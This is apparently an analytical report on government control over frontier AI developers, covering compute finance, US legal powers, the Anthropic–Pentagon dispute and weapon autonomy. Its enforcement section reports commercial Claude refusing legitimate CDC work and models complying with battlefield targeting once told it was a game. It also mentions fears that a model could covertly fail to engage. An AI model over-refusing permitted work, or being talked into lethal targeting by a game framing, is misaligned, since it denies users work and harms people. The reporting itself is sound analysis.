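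Developers also use a lot of computing power before the final run to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The Chinese figures are less certain because they depend on assumptions about rental prices and how efficiently the chips ran.

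A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power, has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The largest figures are for capital spending, which is everything a company spends on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion after their third-quarter results.

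| What the money pays for | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| The most expensive single training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Poleg, July 2026 |
| OpenAI's research compute for a year | $5 billion, including about $500 million for final runs | Denain and Wu, for 2024 |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| All of OpenAI's compute for a year | About $50 billion | Epoch AI, planned for 2026 |
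| Amazon's capital spending for a year | $220 billion | Fitzgerald, planned for 2026 |
| Capital spending by all four companies | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald, planned for 2026 |

### Chips and electricity

Most of the money goes on chips and the servers that hold them. Epoch AI puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. Researchers compare mixes of different chips by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. The world had around 20 million by May 2026.

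Developers reserve chips years ahead. Tom's Hardware added up every computing deal named in Anthropic's prospectus and reached about $800 billion, including upper limits and estimates (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower total in its title. Anthropic cannot easily cancel most of these deals. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can leave its agreement with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

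Electricity costs much less than chips but takes longer to arrange. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the power needs of the leading machines had doubled about every year since 2019. If that continues, the largest machine in 2030 will need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to limit growth before chips or money do, though companies could avoid this limit by splitting a training run between sites.

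### Capital

Even the richest companies are starting to need outside money. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the large technology companies, including SpaceX, plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Of the five, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital investment. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

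Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day after the third-quarter results, partly because of this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. In August, Epoch AI had judged from Anthropic's case that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The fall in October makes that less certain, but none of the four companies has cut its plans by much. Microsoft reduced its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

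Anthropic has less money to draw on. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware estimates that the computing power Anthropic has ordered will cost more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue each year.

### Staff, data and time

Pilz and colleagues note that researchers' pay is a substantial and growing part of the cost of AI development. The leading developers can afford high salaries. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, both more than any technology company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public firms. A government that wanted to hire the same people would have to compete with those salaries.

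Developers now use existing models to write new training material, so part of the cost of data is included in spending on compute. Denain and Wu count this as research compute, and companies rarely publish a breakdown of that category. Distillation is another source of data. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

No amount of money removes the delays entirely. Anthropic links its recent revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus supercomputer in just over four months, but even 16 months would normally be impressive for such a project. Power plants larger than three gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. The largest training runs have also lengthened by about 40% a year. An army with unlimited funding would therefore still need a year or more to build what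 the leading companies have today, unless it took over or rented what they had already built.

### Who owns the computers

Governments owned most of the leading AI supercomputers as recently as 2019. To find out how this had changed, Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, along with 225 older ones. They found the machines through automated web searches, existing lists and company announcements, then looked up each one's chips, owner and location by hand. They included machines with suitable chips and at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one in the world at the time.

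A machine counted as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. A third category covered machines with shared ownership and private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

The private share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. In 2019 the most powerful machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Its hardware cost about $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

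The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so one missing machine could change the shares noticeably. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shift toward company ownership reliable, and possibly larger than measured, because governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do. That reasoning applies better to scientific laboratories than to intelligence agencies, whose classified computers would be missing from the data.

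Ownership has since become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch counts chips, while Pilz and colleagues counted supercomputers, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips, called TPUs.

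Developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies, which also need them for other products and for cloud customers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
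| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These are Epoch AI's estimates. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

A developer that rents computing power depends on companies that may also be its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have also invested in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A large cloud company could therefore restrict a frontier developer it doesn't own by declining to sell it more capacity when a contract ends.

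### The Manhattan Project and Apollo at today's scale

People who propose a national AI project usually compare it with the atomic bomb or the moon landings. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* found that the bomb and moon programmes each cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their most expensive years, 1946 and 1966 respectively.

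Berg and Ho calculated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that 0.4% of GDP in mid-2025 was about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of some $30.5 trillion. If GDP has since grown by 5%, the same share is now about $128 billion.

The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026, about $730 billion, is six times the mid-2025 sum and about 2.4% of that year's GDP. Berg and Ho also used a larger benchmark of 0.8%, or $244 billion, for all of NASA at its peak. The Congressional Research Service's figures suggest a share nearer 0.6%, since Apollo took $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion budget in 1966. The companies plan to spend three times even the larger benchmark.

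However, most of that $730 billion will not pay for training frontier models. The companies also buy buildings and equipment for their other businesses, and they rent out AI chips to thousands of customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the leading developers use a minority of the world's AI computing power. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world total that Epoch AI estimated for May 2026.

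If 30% of the $730 billion goes on computing power for frontier developers, that is $219 billion. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and the same split would leave about $110 billion for research. If a tenth of that pays for final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, about $11 billion would go to those runs. This estimate is rough because the proportions come from different years and companies, and other developers divide their compute differently. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use made up at least 66% of compute spending in the first half of 2026.

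On these assumptions, frontier AI research receives about as much money each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, in today's terms. But five competing developers split that money and repeat much of each other's work.

The comparison has other gaps. The companies' capital spending leaves out salaries, while the Manhattan Project's budget paid for scientists as well as factories. Some of the companies' data centres are abroad. The US government was the bomb's only customer and didn't need to make a profit from it.

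A state can also keep paying when costs get out of control, while a company would have to explain the overrun to its investors. The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million and ended up costing $2.2 billion. According to the general who ran it, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while they "remained completely in the dark" about the project's purpose.

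### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 took and 500 times as much as Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote in July 2025. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI resources and spend the same share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They were estimating what the supply of chips and power would allow, not recommending or predicting such a project.

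They estimated the computing power in two ways, first by calculating how much $244 billion a year would buy over three years. They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware, that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year, and that the project would run all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. After doubling the result to account for less precise but faster arithmetic, they got 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

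The other method was to forecast Nvidia's sales and assume the project would take over most of the AI chips in the United States. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because American companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They estimated that enough generating capacity would cost about $8 billion, much less than the chips, and noted that the government could use emergency powers to have its orders filled first.

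The calculation shows what the hardware could do, but a developer can't safely start a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it without first doing a series of smaller experiments, which take time even with unlimited chips. Berg and Ho also warned that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, could cut off the supply just when a government wanted to begin.

Private spending has since passed the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho took as the scale of a national effort. Amazon alone now plans to spend $220 billion. A national project would therefore bring little new money to the industry, but it could put competitors' chips to work on one model. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the chips would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Epoch AI's later figures suggest a similar gain, because the five developers together used 3.5 times as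 much compute as OpenAI alone.

### What governments spend now

The United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, so the Pentagon's budget is large enough to pay for frontier AI. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost about 4% of that budget, and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project about 12%. But the money already goes to existing forces and weapons programmes, so Congress would have to reallocate it.

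The Pentagon has so far paid frontier developers very little by comparison. The four contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $800 million in total, less than 0.1% of a year's defence spending. The Pentagon also spends money on drones, intelligence software and many other uses of AI, but that money does not fund the training of frontier models.

The government's own computing programmes have fallen further behind. The El Capitan supercomputer is at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and does scientific calculations as well as AI work. Congress would have to fund the secure computing sites in President Trump's June order.

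In China the state has more reason to pay, because companies there earn much less from AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the six leading Chinese AI firms earned about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 1 trillion yuan infrastructure plan that Harris and Harris cited is worth about $139 billion at the average 2025 exchange rate. That is more than the Manhattan Project would cost today if it took the same share of American GDP, but less than a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

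The difference in computing power is larger still. In Pilz and colleagues' data, machines in the United States had the computing power of 850,000 H100s in March 2025, compared with 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. Chinese public money can make up for low revenue, but it cannot buy the advanced chips that the American government bars companies from selling to China.

### Who can pay alone

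Like large companies, the American government could afford to build a frontier model, and China's probably could too. Neither government has the companies' experienced research teams, and the American government doesn't own enough chips.

| Who pays | Can it pay alone? | What it needs from others | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies with their own data centres | Mostly, with growing help from investors | Electricity, building permits and, for most, Nvidia's chips | Five: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX |
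| Frontier developers that rent | No | Other companies' data centres, and investors' money | Two: OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The American government | Yes, if Congress agrees | The companies' chips and researchers | One |
| The Chinese government | Probably | Advanced chips and its companies' researchers | One |
| Developers some months behind the frontier | Often, at a much lower cost | Rented chips, and methods that the leaders have already tested | More each year |

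Each of the five large companies could pay for a frontier model, though not all of them have one. They need the state more for electricity and permission to build than for money. Even Amazon could benefit from a government that offers federal land or a faster power connection. For now, the financial evidence best fits a future led by companies, but a partnership with the government would become more likely if electricity turns out to be the main constraint, as Pilz and colleagues expect.

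Few countries other than the United States and China look able to compete. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database that those two account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Britain, Germany and Japan once had some of the leading supercomputers but now have only a small share of AI computing.

Building AI slightly behind the most powerful costs far less. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai $216 million, both less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A medium-sized company or a small state could afford that. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI believes used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some developers will build several of them, so there will be fewer developers than models.

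The number of developers able to pay for the best model could shrink over the same period. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading supercomputer had nearly doubled every year. At that rate, the leading machine will cost $200 billion in 2030, close to Amazon's capital budget for 2026. If investors refuse to pay for machines of that size, OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to have trouble before Google or Microsoft, which have large incomes from other businesses. A government that wanted a share in a frontier developer could then get one by offering to fund it.

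## What legal authority a state has over AI developers and military use

A government can also control a frontier developer without paying if the law lets officials give the company orders. Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. American law imposes no such general duty, so US officials have to rely on narrower powers, which range from enforcing contract terms to seizing a company.

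### Contracts and voluntary tests

The government's weakest power is the one any customer has, to propose terms to a supplier and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses. In 1940 the Supreme Court recognised that officials have broad freedom to choose suppliers. But as a customer, the government gets only what the company agrees to, and officials may not use a contract to punish a supplier for its opinions.

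The Pentagon has used contract terms with every frontier developer it buys from. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin, in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, gives an unusually full public account of a state's dispute with a frontier developer.

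Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing, in which developers let government specialists, such as those at the NSA, examine a model before its release. An executive order binds federal agencies rather than private companies, so a developer can decline the tests or release a model against the testers' advice. Testing still matters because officials need to know what a model can do before they decide whether to use a stronger legal power.

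### Export controls and secrecy rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models followed this pattern, which would explain why they covered the company's own foreign employees.

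Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, so a developer has fewer grounds for challenging them in court. However, export controls only allow officials to stop a transfer, not to obtain a model or change how it behaves. The controls don't normally cover technology a company has already published, so they largely exclude open-weight models. It is also unclear whether using a model to answer a foreign customer's question over the internet counts as an export, since the customer never receives the weights. The government lifted the June controls within weeks, so a court had little time to consider this question.

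Secrecy rules apply mainly to work for the government. Officials can classify information that the government owns, controls or pays a company to produce, which can include a military version of a model. People with security clearances can go to prison for revealing classified information. Frontier developers have accepted these rules to get military work. Anthropic, for example, obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after the Pentagon vetted it for 18 months.

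Research that a company funds itself is mostly outside this system. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private inventor's patent application secret, but a developer can avoid this by not applying for a patent. Developers usually protect model weights as trade secrets anyway.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government make a company accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the government demand information from an industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

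In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. He did not carry out the threat, so the courts never had to decide whether the act would have allowed it.

The rules that implement the act let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it does not sell Claude without a usage policy. The government could have replied that it wanted the model the company had already delivered, with two prohibitions removed from the contract. That reply would have been weaker if the government had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests, because the company would then have had to make a new product.

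### Atomic energy and steel

The US government has never seized a frontier AI developer. The best evidence on whether it could comes from two events in the years after the Second World War.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs and of the plants that produced it. The act also made information about atomic weapons secret no matter who discovered it, so a scientist who had never worked for the government could break the law by publishing an original idea. A civilian commission took over the atomic program from the army. In 1954, Congress loosened the monopoly by allowing companies to own nuclear reactors.

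Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but the 1946 act was an easy case because the state had paid for the bomb and already owned nearly all the plants. Taking over frontier AI would mean taking property from investors, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. According to Adevărul, Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of its shares. That is about one and a half times what the United States spends on defence in a year.

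A president who acted without Congress would be in a much weaker position. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures in labour disputes. Truman could have tried to requisition the mills under the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers called that procedure too slow. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

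The steel case is a good reason to doubt that a president could nationalise OpenAI by decree. It offers less protection against officials who only take a copy of a model. The steel companies got their mills back after eight weeks. A judge could order the government to delete copied model weights, but checking that no copy remained would be very hard.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

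The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the public one. This policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk at the time.

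In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with the Pentagon's Emil Michael from early December until early March.

Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy many kinds of records about people, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions. He objected to lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

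On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". But he said no supplier would have a veto over the department, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

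At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close". They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. The military meanwhile used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

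### Why two courts reached opposite results

On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's measures against Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers had told her that the department distrusted the company because it tried to limit military use of Claude, not because it disagreed in public, and that Anthropic could in theory update Claude in a way that endangered national security (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

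On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin gave her main ruling on 27 August. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and controls when to install it, and that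 many other software suppliers could present the same risk.

In the judge's view, Anthropic stood out only because it had questioned and publicly criticised the Pentagon's position. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Officials had also broken their own procedures, which assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

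Anthropic relied on the steel case to argue that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using Claude, but Lin ruled that the company had not shown this. Her final order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges applied a broader law than Lin had, but they also disagreed with her about the Constitution. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the difference between the laws, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinions.

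| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether motive matters | Yes: the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No: what matters is the effect on the product |
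| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through Claude itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it could do so by training the model, so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Lin found that the two prohibitions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

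Each description is partly right. Before delivering a Claude model, Anthropic trains it to refuse some requests, and the company cannot change the model afterwards. The disagreement is therefore about whether Anthropic had trained the two prohibitions into Claude Gov or would train them into a later version.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

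On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question.

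The two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of defence work but free to sell to the rest of the government, as in its October discount deal.

### The argument for leaving the decision to elected officials

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy rather than sabotage. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws that bind the armed forces, and judges can rule against officials who break them, but nobody elects Anthropic's executives. A supplier that prohibits a lawful use of AI is substituting its own judgement for that of voters, Congress and the courts. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records the department's position that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform.

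Another, more practical argument against supplier restrictions is that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" have no exact boundaries, and an officer can't consult a supplier's lawyers during a battle. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. If his account is right, company executives would have had a say in an emergency. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, since a system built from ten companies' software could be subject to ten different policies.

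These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms, but much weaker reasons for telling other companies to avoid Anthropic, since a customer with several suppliers can follow its own judgement by buying from another. Anthropic never denied the Pentagon's right to reject its terms, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The democratic argument also depends on the law setting the right limits. Officials often interpret the law themselves, sometimes in secret, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are its own policy, which it can change without a vote in Congress. Anthropic probably knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. An aircraft maker tells its customers how much weight a plane can carry but lets them decide whether to exceed the limit in an emergency. Anthropic's contract would have taken that kind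 of decision away from the Pentagon.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael said on CNBC that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that this makes Anthropic a supply chain risk, because companies that supply the Pentagon with weapons cannot rely on Claude. The court record describes only two remaining prohibitions, both much narrower. He may have been referring to the usage policy for ordinary customers.

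### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that accepted "lawful operational use". OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and the deal included OpenAI's own limit on autonomous weapons.

The limit OpenAI published resembles one of Anthropic's that the Pentagon had just rejected, but it applies only where the law or the department's own policy requires human control. If officials changed the policy, OpenAI's limit would change with it, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. This may be why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limit but not Anthropic's.

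Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work. It is harder to tell whether Google obtained a similar limit, because The Intercept's documents did not include Google's contract for the classified networks.

The Pentagon also wanted OpenAI's model to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes the phrase "minimal refusal rates" from the disputed contract update. OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft.

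The government's account has been less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording. A contract that allows every lawful use is less useful to the Pentagon if the model is trained to refuse some of those uses.

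Some OpenAI and Google employees have sided with Anthropic against their own companies' interests, filing a brief in a personal capacity to support it in the D.C. Circuit. Google employees had objected to their company's military ties before then. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and at least five Google DeepMind employees reportedly resigned over those ties in the following months.

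Employees at any one AI company now have less influence over military use than Google employees had during the Project Maven protests of 2018, because the Pentagon can buy comparable models from several other companies. Researchers could regain that influence if those at all the leading developers objected together, because neither the companies nor the government can easily replace them.

### How a limit on military use is enforced or fails

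A contract can limit military use only if someone notices when the customer breaks it. Anthropic has almost no way to detect a breach. According to Lin's August order, the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The company would probably learn of a forbidden use only from an official, a contractor or the press.

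A supplier can also create distrust by asking how its product is used. An Anthropic executive asked a company that supplies software to the Pentagon about the use of Claude in a particular operation. Michael later gave this as a reason for distrusting Anthropic, although Amodei had already confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use.

If Anthropic discovered a breach, it could sue or withhold new versions, but it could not shut down the version already on the Pentagon's computers. Other developers are likely to be in the same position, because Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to prevent suppliers from switching off AI that the armed forces depend on.

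A developer can also train the model to refuse requests, which works even on a network the developer cannot see. But the model may refuse legitimate work too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Trained refusals are not very dependable either. The start-up Vals gave leading models simulated battlefield tasks and found that they rarely refused to identify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. When a model did refuse, researchers could often get it to comply by telling it the battle was a game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was developing more safeguards.

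Vals's tests make it seem less likely that Claude would "fail to engage", as the D.C. Circuit feared. But Vals tested a commercial Claude model rather than Claude Gov, and even a rare refusal could be disastrous in a missile-defence system. A military that wants no refusals can train them out of an open-weight model without a supplier being able to object.

The people best placed to monitor classified work are inside the government. Inspectors general investigate their own departments, and congressional committees can question officials in secret. But their task is to enforce the law and government policy, so they have little reason to stop a lawful use of AI that breaks a supplier's contract.

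### What Congress and the courts could still change

Anthropic accepts that the state decides what its own forces use, but a company can still choose what to sell. Neither court ruled that the government may compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. However, the D.C. Circuit made refusal more expensive, because a designated company also loses business with defence contractors. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

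If the full court leaves the ruling in place, it could affect every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and the majority counted such training as manipulation of the product. The defense secretary could then choose which developers to treat as a security risk, if he could justify the choice on national security grounds. If the full court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude but would have more difficulty making its contractors do the same.

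No court has yet considered whether the government could force a developer to retrain a model, or take a copy of the weights in an emergency. Under Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 steel seizure case, the answer would depend largely on what Congress had authorised. The Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote with factories in mind, is the most likely source of such authority.

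Congress could also settle the original disagreement by passing laws against AI surveillance of Americans and against weapons that kill without human control. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would then exclude both uses, and the Pentagon could no longer object that a company had made the decision, because elected officials would have made it.

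## Automated killing: weapons and targeting

Without a law from Congress, the Pentagon largely decides for itself how much of an attack to automate. Armed forces are automating two separate jobs, hitting targets and finding them. A small computer on a drone can hit a target, while finding targets is done with large software systems that increasingly include frontier models.

### Degrees of autonomy

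An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where. Many weapons automate only part of this process.

| Degree | Who selects the target | What the person does during the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
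| Remote control | A person | Steers all the way to the target | An ordinary first-person-view drone |
| Automatic final approach | A person | Marks the target, then lets the drone finish | Drones with guidance modules in Ukraine |
| Approval | Software | Approves each attack | The Bullfrog gun |
| Supervision | Software | Watches, and can stop the attack | The Phalanx gun on American warships |
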